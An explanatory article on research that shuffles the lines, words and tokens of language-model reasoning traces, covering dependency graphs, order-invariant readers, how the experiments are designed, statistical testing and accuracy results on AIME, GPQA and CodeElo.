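# Does the order of steps in a language model's reasoning trace matter? What shuffling experiments show

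## Reasoning traces, and what it would mean to read one without regard to order

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It is also called a chain of thought, which implies that each step depends on the one before. A trace for a mathematics problem usually does look like this, restating the problem, deriving a result, using that result to derive another, and ending with a number. Yet when researchers split a finished trace into lines, shuffle them and give them back to a model, the model often still answers correctly. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), shuffling caused almost no loss of accuracy on competition mathematics. The conclusion to draw from this depends on how a model could be reading the shuffled lines to get the right answer.

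### Writing a trace, reading one, and explaining with one

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model does this at length before it answers. As Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, set out the procedure, the model samples the trace until it produces a marker that ends the thinking, and then samples the answer with both the question and the trace in view. For a question q and an output of l tokens o₁, …, oₗ (trace and answer together), the probability of the whole output is

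p(o | q) = p(o₁ | q) × p(o₂ | q, o₁) × … × p(oₗ | q, o₁, …, oₗ₋₁).

A language model writes a reasoning trace in order, generating each token from only the tokens before it. The fifth line can therefore depend on the fourth, but not the reverse.

Chen and colleagues write the answering stage as P(a | q, r), the probability of an answer a given the question q and a trace r. In this stage, r is just text in the model's input, and an experimenter can replace it with other text. A *reader* is a model that receives a finished trace and must produce an answer from it. The reader is often the same model that wrote the trace, but reading a trace and writing one are different tasks.

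A good order for writing a reasoning trace need not be the only good order for reading it. A model that writes a conclusion before its derivation has to work out the derivation without writing it down, and it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. A person reading the conclusion first doesn't have this problem. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) point to mathematicians' habit of stating a lemma before its proof. They rewrote traces so that each sub-conclusion came before the reasoning for it, and also cut the "hmm" and "wait". In a small questionnaire study with 31 completed forms, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

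Using a trace to explain how the model got its answer is a third activity, and a more ambitious one, because it assumes that the computation went the way the text goes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can help a model reach a correct answer without being a valid derivation of that answer, let alone a record of how the model reached it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's internal activity, the raw trace, the provider's summary of that trace, and the explanation a user finally gets. Information can be lost or distorted at each step. Shuffling experiments change the trace a model reads, so they don't directly test faithfulness, which is the degree to which the trace a model wrote reflects what actually produced its answer.

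### Six steps and four valid orders

Shuffling a trace requires dividing it into *steps*, which in practice are lines or sentences. *CRoS* (2026) treats each non-empty line as a step, while *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses sentences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, split at blank lines and then adjust the boundaries by looking for words that commonly open a step. These methods are meant to produce pieces that keep their meaning when moved, but none finds the "true" divisions of an argument. Larger pieces preserve more of the original order within them.

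Chen and colleagues print a full trace for a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination: find the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. The trace is long-winded. It works out the same remainder more than once, wonders whether b + 7 could be negative, checks both solutions and states the answer, 70, seven times. Boiled down, the argument has six steps:

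- A. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7.
- B. 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56.
- C. So b + 7 divides 56.
- D. Since b is above 9, b + 7 is above 16.
- E. So b + 7 is 28 or 56.
- F. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

A *dependency graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a strict rule for drawing the arrows. The parents of a step, meaning the steps with arrows into it, are a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, one can derive it. By that rule A has no parents, because it follows from the question alone. B needs A for the expression 9b + 7. C takes the 56 from B and uses A to turn the question's condition into a statement about b + 7. D needs only the fact, given in the question, that b is above 9. E needs both C and D, and F needs E. The graph is a line from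 A through B, C and E to F, with an extra arrow from A to C and another from D to E.

The arrows in such a graph never form a cycle, because the model generates each step from earlier text only. This makes it a directed acyclic graph, and any listing that puts every step after all the steps it depends on is a topological ordering. Zhang and colleagues observe that the order on the page is one such ordering. There are usually others. In this example, A, B, C, E and F must keep their relative order, but D can go in any of four places before E: ahead of A, between A and B, between B and C, or after C. Six steps can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, and only four of those are valid, so a random shuffle has a 1 in 180 chance of producing a valid order.

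The count of four orders depends on which steps we think rely on others. We could say that D also needs A, since nobody would think of b + 7 before translating the numerals, which leaves three orders. Or we could treat B as an algebraic identity that needs no earlier step, which gives eight. On any of these counts, a random shuffle almost certainly breaks the argument by putting a step before one it depends on.

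### What is left after a shuffle

Suppose the shuffle produces E, B, F, D, A, C:

- So b + 7 is 28 or 56.
- 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56.
- So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.
- Since b is above 9, b + 7 is above 16.
- In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7.
- So b + 7 divides 56.

This order doesn't work as a proof, because it opens with a conclusion and closes with a premise of that conclusion. A reader who wants the answer can still copy it from the third line. Without that line, the reader can take the two values of b + 7 from the first line, subtract 7 from each and add the results. Without the first line as well, the reader still has "b + 7 divides 56" and "b + 7 is above 16", which are complete statements, and can combine them in either order by listing the divisors of 56. The reader has to return to the question only if C is also removed, and must then apply the question's divisibility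 condition to A and B.

The example is easier to follow out of order because b means the same thing in every line. Much of what models write is less self-contained. The printed trace includes the lines "Those > 16: 28,56" and "Hence solutions as above", and in a shuffled copy "those" and "above" refer to whatever happens to come before them. How much a shuffle destroys depends on how many lines refer to neighbouring lines in this way, as well as on the logic of the problem.

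### Order-invariance

Write f for a reader, q for the question and s₁, …, sₜ for the steps. The reader is *order-invariant* if

f(q, s₁, …, sₜ) = f(q, s_σ(1), …, s_σ(t)) for every permutation σ,

that is, if it gives the same output however the steps are arranged. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, state the same property for functions whose input is a set, where there is no order to respect in the first place.

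The definition constrains only a model's outputs, so a model can satisfy it and still register the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems made of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, listing each problem's rules in 50 different orders. Tao then measured how distinctly the models' internal states separated one ordering from another. More accurate models tended to separate the orderings more sharply. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.86 in one of the two-step settings and 0.62 in the three-step setting, where it became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size. The study reordered a problem's premises, not a reasoning trace, and a correlation across models does not show that encoding the order helps. Still, the result is enough to show that we can't infer from an unchanged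 answer that a model is blind to order.

### Three kinds of reader

The first kind of reader, a *chain-following reader*, goes through the steps once, top to bottom, and accepts a step only if it has already accepted every step it depends on. Given the shuffled trace above, it rejects E (no C or D yet), B (no A) and F (no E). It accepts D and A, then rejects C because it never accepted B. It ends without an answer, having established only that b + 7 is above 16 and what two numerals mean. On this problem, it succeeds on the four valid orders and fails on the other 716. The phrase "chain of thought" suggests this kind of reader, but if shuffling barely hurts a model's performance, the model is not reading this way.

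A *structure-recovering reader* ignores the order on the page and works out from content which steps depend on which. C mentions 56, which comes from B, and E has the form of a conclusion from a divisibility claim and a lower bound. Once the reader has rebuilt this graph, it puts the steps into any one of the four valid orders and follows them, since all four give the same chain of inferences. Its output depends only on which steps are present, so it is order-invariant even though it reasons through the argument.

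Some evidence suggests language models could read this way. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a logic puzzle and a single statement from its proof, without the worked solution. They then trained simple linear probes to predict, from the models' internal states, how deep in the proof the statement sits and which other statements it connects to. The probes did far better than a baseline that saw only which words occurred, and for Qwen3-14B they worked best around layer 25. The models' internal states therefore contain information about how statements depend on each other, but decoding it from single statements does not show that a model uses it to repair a scrambled trace. Chen and colleagues do conjecture that "relational" rather than positional structure governs how a model extracts the answer from the traces they shuffled, though they call this speculative.

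An *additive reader* does something much simpler. It starts with some leaning toward or against each candidate answer, and each step nudges that leaning by a fixed amount. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, the rule for a candidate answer a is

log-odds(a) = w₀(a, q) + w(s₁; a, q) + … + w(sₜ; a, q).

As an example with invented weights, suppose the candidate is 70 and the base term is −4.6, which is a probability of about 1%. A contributes 0, B 0.5, C 1, D 0.5, E 2 and F 5. The total is 4.4, or about 99%. Without F it is −0.6, or about 35%. Addition gives the same total in any order, so this reader is order-invariant too. Its distinguishing feature is that the weight of a step never depends on which other steps are present, so E contributes 2 with or without C and D.

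The *bag of evidence* view holds that a reader uses a trace as an unordered collection of clues. The name comes from bag-of-words models in text classification, which keep a document's words but discard their order. The weak form of the view claims only order-invariance, so a structure-recovering reader satisfies it. The strong form claims that each clue adds weight to an answer independently of the others, which is true only of the additive reader. It is easy to report evidence for the weak form as evidence for the strong one.

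An order-invariant reader can do far more than add up weights, as a theorem in *Deep Sets* shows. Zaheer and colleagues proved that a function on sets of items from a countable universe, such as the possible lines of text, is order-invariant exactly when it can be written as ρ(Σ φ(x)), where φ turns each item x into a code and ρ is applied to the sum of the codes. The additive reader is the special case in which each code is a plain weight and the sum, plus the base term, is the log-odds. But ρ can be any function. With a suitable φ, the sum identifies exactly which steps are in the set, provided no step repeats, and ρ can then rebuild the dependency graph and work through it. Shuffling the steps leaves the sum unchanged for both readers, so no number of shuffles can distinguish them.

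Changing the content of a step will distinguish a structure-recovering reader from an additive one. Suppose C in the example is changed to "So b + 7 divides 48" and the other five steps stay the same. For a structure-recovering reader, E no longer follows from C and D, so F is no longer supported either. This reader might lose confidence in 70, or might use the altered step to get 24 and 48 as the values of b + 7, which give bases 17 and 41 and a sum of 58. For an additive reader, only the weight of C changes, and E and F support 70 as strongly as before.

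There are also problems that an additive reader cannot solve whatever its weights. Tao's rules supply one. The question asks for G(F(3)). One pair of lines is either F(3) = 7 and F(5) = 9, or the same with the values swapped. The other is either G(7) = −2 and G(9) = 4, or again with the values swapped. With neither pair swapped the answer is −2, with one swapped it is 4, and with both swapped it is −2 again. Let k be the reader's initial preference for −2 over 4, let x and x′ be what the original and swapped F lines add to that preference, and let y and y′ be the same for the G lines. To get all four cases right the reader needs

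k + x + y > 0 and k + x′ + y′ > 0, but k + x′ + y < 0 and k + x + y′ < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2k + x + x′ + y + y′ > 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum below zero, which is impossible. A structure-recovering reader gets all four cases right in any line order because it looks up what F does to 3 before choosing the relevant G line.

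## How a shuffling test is built

No experiment can fully check order-invariance, because a trace of 50 lines has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. Researchers typically try only a handful. They collect traces from a model, cut each trace into steps, shuffle the steps, give the shuffled text to a reader, and compare the reader's answers with those it gives on the original text. Each stage involves choices, some of which can change the conclusion about whether order matters.

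### Collecting traces

Chen and colleagues collected traces from three models (OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1) and had each model read its own, so a mismatch in style between writer and reader could not cause errors. They sampled 10 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2025). They also used competitive programming problems from CodeElo and graduate-level science questions with four options each from GPQA-Diamond. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) tests eight pairings of writer and reader, some of them with two different models. The mixed pairings show whether a trace also helps a reader that would have written it differently.

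Researchers also have to decide which traces to keep. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, ran three small models on 500 grade-school mathematics problems and kept only the traces that had led to a correct answer. When two of the models read these traces back intact, they scored 99.6% and 100%, so shuffling could do almost nothing to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues also kept traces that had led to wrong answers. In their data, a shuffle can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and such gains can hide losses.

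Liu's third model, Gemma-2-2B, reproduced only 60% of its correct answers even with its intact traces inserted. Liu attributes this to how the inserted text interacts with the model's chat format. The fair baseline for a shuffled trace is therefore the model's score with the intact trace inserted in the same way, not its score when it first solved the problem.

### Cutting: from lines down to tokens

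Cutting at line breaks and cutting at sentence ends can give quite different tests. In the trace about number bases, as Chen and colleagues print it, one line of eight sentences contains the whole derivation of the condition that b + 7 divides 56. A line shuffle keeps that derivation intact, while a sentence shuffle scatters it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, cut at punctuation, which would scatter it too. If a model has numbered its steps, a reader could use the numbers to restore the original order, so an experimenter who wants to prevent this has to remove them before shuffling.

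Researchers also shuffle smaller units, to find out how much structure a reader needs:

| Unit shuffled | What stays intact |
|---|---|
| Lines or sentences | Every statement |
| Words within each line | The order of the lines, and which words belong to which line |
| Blocks of n words | Word order inside each block |
| Words | Each word |
| Tokens | Only words and pieces of words that form a single token |

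Wang and Wei divide a trace into consecutive blocks of n words, ignoring grammar, and shuffle the blocks. For example, if a block of three begins at the start of "So b + 7 is 28 or 56", the blocks are "So b +", "7 is 28" and "or 56" plus the first word of the next line. With n = 1, this is an ordinary word shuffle. Token shuffling is harsher still, because a tokenizer may split a long number or an unusual word into several tokens, which the shuffle then separates.

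To place block shuffling on the scale between word shuffling and sentence shuffling, Wang and Wei define

GR(n) = (accuracy with blocks of n − accuracy with words shuffled) / (accuracy with sentences shuffled − accuracy with words shuffled).

In one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy was 69.6% when single words were shuffled, 78.3% when blocks of three words were shuffled, and 83.5% when whole sentences were shuffled. GR(3) is therefore 8.7/13.9, or 0.63, so shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words recovers 63% of the accuracy that word shuffling loses relative to sentence shuffling.

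Only the top row of the table tests whether the order of *steps* matters. A word shuffle also destroys the statements, so the text no longer shows which quantity equals which. If accuracy falls under a word shuffle, the reader may have needed the statements but not their order.

### How far a permutation departs from the original

A random permutation can leave a short trace almost as it was. To prevent this, *CRoS* uses Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. Take every pair of steps. A pair is concordant if the two steps still stand in their original order, and discordant if they have swapped. For t steps,

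τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (t(t − 1)/2),

where the denominator is the number of all pairs. The original order has τ = 1 and the reversed order τ = −1. The average over random permutations is 0.

Suppose a shuffle puts four steps in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Of the six pairs of steps, two are reversed (1 and 2, 3 and 4) and four are still in order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. *CRoS* sets a ceiling of 0.3, so it rejects this order and draws again. It allows up to 200 draws, and if none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest τ. It uses two permutations per trace and skips traces with fewer than four steps. It also discards permutations that leave the text unchanged, which can happen when a trace repeats a line.

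The ceiling matters mainly for short traces. It excludes nine of the 24 possible orders of four steps. With 50 steps, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.1 under random shuffling, so the ceiling excludes only about one shuffle in a thousand.

Tau measures how far steps have moved, which is a poor guide to how much the reordering damages the logic. In the six-step argument from A to F, swapping A and B gives τ = 13/15, or 0.87, and breaks the argument because B depends on A. Moving D to the front gives a lower τ, 0.6, but leaves the argument valid. The thoroughly shuffled order E, B, F, D, A, C has a τ of −1/3. A low τ almost certainly means broken dependencies in a tightly linked argument, but in a trace of independent checks even a complete reversal might break none.

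Some experiments use a chosen order instead of a random one. Liu reversed the steps in one condition. In another, Liu shuffled every step except the one containing the answer, which stayed at the end. In a third, Liu moved that step to the front. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of moving the answer from the effect of disordering the argument.

### Forced and free answers

The reader now has the question and a rearranged trace. In the free condition, it continues however it likes and may reason further before answering. In the forced condition, the experimenter writes the opening of the answer, and the reader has to complete it at once. Chen and colleagues used "Thus, the answer is" for mathematics and science. They made the forced condition their main one because of what happened on AIME 2025 when they removed the trace altogether:

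| Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) | Intact trace, free | Intact trace, forced | No trace, free | No trace, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00 | 78.00 | 28.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33 | 91.33 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.00 | 88.67 | 46.33 | 0.00 |

With an intact trace, the results are nearly the same whether the model is free to reason further or must answer directly. Without a trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solves almost half the problems if it is free to reason and none if it isn't. A model that is free to reason could therefore ignore a useless trace, solve the problem from scratch and appear to have tolerated the shuffle. Forcing it to answer directly prevents this.

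Forcing also makes the test stricter, because a structure-recovering reader might need to write the steps out in a sensible order before it could use them, and a forced reader has no room to do so. Success is therefore good evidence that the reader can use the shuffled text directly, but a reader that fails might have succeeded if it could have written a few lines first. Forcing doesn't stop all computation, since a model can do some arithmetic internally while producing a single token.

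Forcing constrains the reader much less on programming problems. The forced answer opens with "Thus, the code is", but the reader still has to write an entire program and can work out the solution as it writes. With no trace, GPT-OSS-120B solved 21.81% of the CodeElo problems with forcing and 23.20% without it, so for this model forcing does little to distinguish reading a trace from solving the problem from scratch.

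A model that only scores traces doesn't write an answer, so there is no choice between forced and free answers. Kim and Kim sampled ten traces per question, shuffled the steps within each, and computed a confidence score for each trace, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. They then selected the trace with the best score and checked whether its answer was right. Shuffling can change which trace is selected, but it doesn't change any trace's answer.

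### What to measure

Most studies report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. This figure depends on how the experimenter extracts the answer from the output. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same set of outputs on grade-school problems with two extraction rules and got 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other. A shuffled trace may well make the model reading it phrase its answer oddly, so a rigid rule could count a change of format as a loss of accuracy.

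Comparing accuracies also misses changes that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 problems, and their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, even though 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Intact and shuffled traces could likewise give equal accuracies even if shuffling changed which problems the model got right.

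The share of answers that change captures this, and it also counts a change from one wrong answer to another. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, used this measure on 18 models that handle both text and images. They presented the same passages, documents, images or answer options in six orders, and counted an item as flipped if any of the six answers differed. They did not shuffle reasoning traces, but the same measure can be used for them. The flip rate grows with the number of orders tried. If each new order independently had a 5% chance of producing a different answer from the first, about 23% of items would flip over six orders. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of orders.

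Some answers change even when the order stays the same, and without same-order repeats, researchers can mistake this noise for sensitivity to order. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that rounding errors can make a model respond differently to identical input on different hardware, even at temperature zero, where it should always pick the most probable token. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which adds random sampling. To correct for this variation, Paruchuri and colleagues also ran the original order six times for two Gemini models and subtracted the flip rate of these repeats from the flip rate across orders.

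Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure something finer. Let l(s) be the average log-probability per token that the reader gives to the trace's original answer after seeing the question and the steps s. *CRoS* defines

F(r) = l(s) − (1/M) × [l(s̃₁) + … + l(s̃_M)],

where r is the trace together with its answer, and s̃₁ to s̃_M are M shuffled versions of the steps. A larger F(r) means that shuffling makes the original answer less likely, whether or not that answer is correct. *CRoS* uses the score as a reward in training.

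Suppose the answer is a single token with probability 0.9 after the intact trace, and 0.6 and 0.45 after two shuffled versions. The natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.51 and −0.80, so F(r) = −0.11 + 0.655, or about 0.55. The reader would still give this answer at 0.6, and at 0.45 if no other answer were more likely. Accuracy might therefore stay the same even though shuffling made the answer much less probable.

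A score near zero is harder to interpret. The reader may be using the steps without regard to order, or it may not be using them because the question is easy enough to answer without them. To tell which, the experimenter needs to test the reader without the trace.

### Baselines

On AIME 2025, a forced reader without a trace scores close to zero, so nearly all of its accuracy with a trace comes from the trace. Multiple-choice questions are different. Blind guessing on GPQA-Diamond gives 25%, and the three forced readers in Chen and colleagues' study scored 36%, 44% and 47% there without any trace. Liu allows for this by measuring how much of the trace's *benefit* survives:

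retention = (accuracy with shuffled trace − accuracy with no trace) / (accuracy with intact trace − accuracy with no trace).

Correcting for the model's score without a trace can change the result a lot. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.21% with intact traces, 55.56% with the words in the traces shuffled, and 44.44% without traces. Dividing the second score by the first suggests that the model kept 78% of its accuracy. Liu's formula subtracts the no-trace score from both before dividing, and by that measure the model kept only 42% of the traces' benefit.

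Random text serves as a further baseline, because a long text might affect the reader whatever it contains. Chen and colleagues replaced every token of a trace with a random one. On AIME 2025, OLMo-3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1 then scored zero, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.54%, more than it did with no trace. On CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the problems when forced to answer without a trace, but solved 17.89% with random tokens. Random tokens contain nothing about the solution, so the zero probably reflects how the model reacts to an empty trace rather than what it can do unaided. Comparing a shuffled trace only with the no-trace baseline would therefore credit it with about 18 points that random tokens also provide.

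Chen and colleagues also replaced each word with one drawn at random according to the trace's word frequencies. This reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 to between 0% and 3.33%, whereas shuffling the words left it above 60%. They conclude that the useful information is in which words appear. But if the draws follow each individual trace's frequencies, an answer stated seven times should still appear about seven times in the random version. A word that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of being lost, and perhaps such losses are enough to ruin the trace. It's also possible that the words were drawn from frequencies pooled over many traces. The random version would then lose the answer along with much else, and the comparison would show less.

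### When "no difference" is evidence

Suppose accuracy is 91% with intact traces and 90% with shuffled ones. Whether this shows that order doesn't matter depends on how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent traces is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 300 traces, it is at most 2.9 points, which is the figure Chen and colleagues give for AIME 2025. At an accuracy of 78%, it is 2.4 points.

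Those 300 traces are not independent, however, because they come from only 30 problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for clustered results. If all ten traces for a problem always succeeded or failed together, 300 traces would carry no more information than 30, and the standard error at 78% would be 7.6 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between that and the 2.4 points that would apply if the traces were independent. In three tests that Miller reanalysed, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles clustering by resampling whole questions, which keeps all the data for each question together. Drawing more traces or permutations per problem reduces the noise within each problem, but not the noise from having only 30 problems.

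Part of the uncertainty disappears if the experimenter compares the two readings of each trace instead of the two overall accuracies, since a hard problem drags both readings down together. McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapt to language models, works this way. Here are invented results for 300 traces:

| | Shuffled: right | Shuffled: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact: right** | 262 | 12 |
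| **Intact: wrong** | 9 | 17 |

Accuracy falls from 274/300 to 271/300, a drop of one percentage point. Only the 21 traces whose result changed help show whether the drop is real. If order made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 9 would then occur about 66% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. Pairing each trace with its shuffled version also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.07/300), or 1.5 points, where 0.07 is the share of traces whose result changed. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 2.4 points.

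The 95% confidence interval for the change still runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2, so the non-significant result is compatible with a real loss of 3 points. A small enough experiment will produce a non-significant result however much order matters. To support a claim of no difference, Singh recommends an equivalence test. The experimenter declares in advance a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. Both tests succeed at the usual 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the invented data, that interval runs from −3.5 to +1.5 points, which fits inside a margin of 5 points but not one of 2, so the result is inconclusive at the tighter margin.

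A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, and McNemar's test detected a difference between the versions for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. A margin of 2 or 3 points could have changed that result, so the experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the data.

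Singh also gives a formula for the number of items needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where d is the share of items whose result changes and m is the margin. With d = 0.07, as in the table, a margin of 2 points needs 1,082 independent traces, and a margin of 1 point needs 4,328. Three hundred could support a margin of about 3.8 points at best, and fewer independent problems would widen it. Wang and Wei have 1,500 readings per condition, enough for a margin of about 1.7 points if the readings are independent and results change at the same rate. The share that changes matters as much as the sample size. When line shuffling takes GPT-OSS-120B from 91.33% to 90.94% on AIME 2025, those two percentages alone don't reveal how many individual answers changed, and so they can't establish how small the true effect must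 be.

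## What happens to the answer when the steps are shuffled

Shuffling the lines or sentences of a trace seldom changes accuracy by more than two or three percentage points on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on programming problems can fall by as much as ten points, or fifteen for a model without instruction tuning. Scrambling the words within sentences usually lowers accuracy more, although two large models could still answer competition problems from a trace with all its words in random order.

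### Mathematics and science questions

Chen and colleagues shuffled the traces of three models at several levels and made each model answer at once from its own shuffled trace. These are their results for competition mathematics:

| Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 78.00 | 91.33 | 88.67 |
| Lines in random order | 78.00 | 90.94 | 89.67 |
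| Words in random order within each line | 72.00 | 90.60 | 90.33 |
| Both lines and words within lines in random order | 72.67 | 82.07 | 89.67 |
| All words in random order | 77.67 | 62.21 | 89.67 |
| All tokens in random order | 1.33 | 3.33 | 16.33 |
| No trace | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the lines did not change OLMo's accuracy. It raised DeepSeek's by one point, or three traces out of 300, and lowered GPT-OSS's by 0.39 points. With only 30 problems, neither change is distinguishable from zero.

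Accuracy here means correct answers divided by successful outputs, so failed outputs don't count as errors. GPT-OSS's 90.94% fits 271 correct answers out of 298, and the 82.07% in the same column fits 238 out of 290. Counting the ten missing outputs as wrong would lower the second figure to 79.33%, but wouldn't change the pattern.

OLMo and DeepSeek do about as well with every word of the trace in random order as with the trace intact. GPT-OSS loses 29 points, and it seems to depend much more on which words share a line than on the order of either words or lines. It still does well when only the lines are shuffled, or only the words within each line. With both shuffled, it still scores 82.07%. When the words are also mixed across lines, its accuracy falls by another 20 points.

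Token shuffling ruins the trace for OLMo and GPT-OSS, which score about what they would without one. Only DeepSeek still gets something from it.

On graduate-level science questions, the results for whole lines are similar:

| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (%) | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 58.08 | 71.21 | 78.79 |
| Lines in random order | 55.56 | 71.21 | 78.79 |
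| Words in random order within each line | 54.55 | 69.70 | 78.79 |
| All words in random order | 47.98 | 55.56 | 69.70 |
| All tokens in random order | 26.77 | 44.44 | 56.06 |
| No trace | 35.86 | 44.44 | 46.97 |

GPT-OSS and DeepSeek score exactly the same with shuffled lines as with intact traces. OLMo gets five fewer questions right out of 198, well within the margin of error. Shuffling the words lowers every model's score by 9 to 16 points. OLMo then keeps 55% of the benefit its traces provide over having no trace, and DeepSeek keeps 71%. Word shuffling may hurt more on science questions than on competition problems because the reader needs a statement about which option is right, while the answer to a competition problem is a number that can stand out by itself.

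### Programming problems

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point for all models in all three domains. Their results for code contradict this, as does OLMo's 2.52-point drop on science questions.

| Problems solved on CodeElo (%) | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 55.91 | 50.25 | 63.48 |
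| Lines in random order | 46.31 | 43.38 | 61.03 |
| Words in random order within each line | 3.94 | 36.03 | 65.69 |
| Both lines and words within lines in random order | 0.49 | 29.41 | 47.30 |
| All words in random order | 0.25 | 31.06 | 27.21 |
| All tokens in random order | 12.81 | 27.45 | 20.83 |
| No trace | 7.64 | 21.81 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the lines lowers OLMo's accuracy by 9.60 points, GPT-OSS's by 6.87 and DeepSeek's by 2.45. With 408 traces per condition, and assuming the shuffled and unshuffled accuracies are independent, these drops are 2.8, 2.0 and 0.7 standard errors. OLMo's drop is hard to explain by chance, GPT-OSS's is borderline, and DeepSeek's could easily be noise.

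Shuffled traces keep most of their value. By Liu's retention formula, which subtracts the no-trace score before dividing, OLMo keeps 80% of the benefit of its traces and GPT-OSS keeps 76%. DeepSeek keeps about 95%, even if we use its 17.89% score with random tokens as the baseline instead of its suspicious no-trace score of zero. So a shuffled trace is much better than none, but order matters for at least one of these models on code.

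With the words scrambled inside each line, OLMo solves fewer problems than it does with no trace, and fewer than the 10.84% it solves after a string of random tokens. OLMo may be copying garbled program text into its answer. Randomising the tokens does less harm, which would fit this explanation, because it leaves little recognisable program text to copy. But DeepSeek solves slightly more problems with words scrambled inside lines than with intact traces, so garbled text doesn't have this effect on every model.

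### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests and, for a reasoning model, to work through a problem before answering. If tolerance of shuffled traces came from this later training, a base model should lack it. Chen and colleagues checked by comparing OLMo with its own base version:

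| Accuracy (%) | AIME: base | AIME: tuned | CodeElo: base | CodeElo: tuned | GPQA: base | GPQA: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 78.33 | 78.00 | 53.20 | 55.91 | 59.60 | 58.08 |
| Lines in random order | 78.67 | 78.00 | 37.93 | 46.31 | 57.07 | 55.56 |
| Words in random order within each line | 78.33 | 72.00 | 34.98 | 3.94 | 59.60 | 54.55 |
| All words in random order | 78.33 | 77.67 | 9.85 | 0.25 | 50.51 | 47.98 |
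| No trace | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.64 | 7.64 | 36.36 | 35.86 |

On mathematics and science, the base model tolerates shuffled lines as well as the tuned one does. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tolerance comes from pretraining. That is reasonable for these two tests, though pretraining data may already include many worked solutions.

On code, the base and tuned models respond differently. When the lines are out of order, the base model falls from 53.20% to 37.93%, a loss of 15 points, while the tuned model loses 10. The difference between those losses is only a little over one standard error, so it doesn't show that tuning helps a model cope with shuffled lines. When the words are scrambled inside each line, the base model still solves 34.98% of the problems and the tuned model only 3.94%, so instruction tuning clearly made OLMo far more fragile to scrambled words. The claim by Chen and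 colleagues that tuning neither helps nor hurts a model in handling disordered traces is true only if we leave code out.

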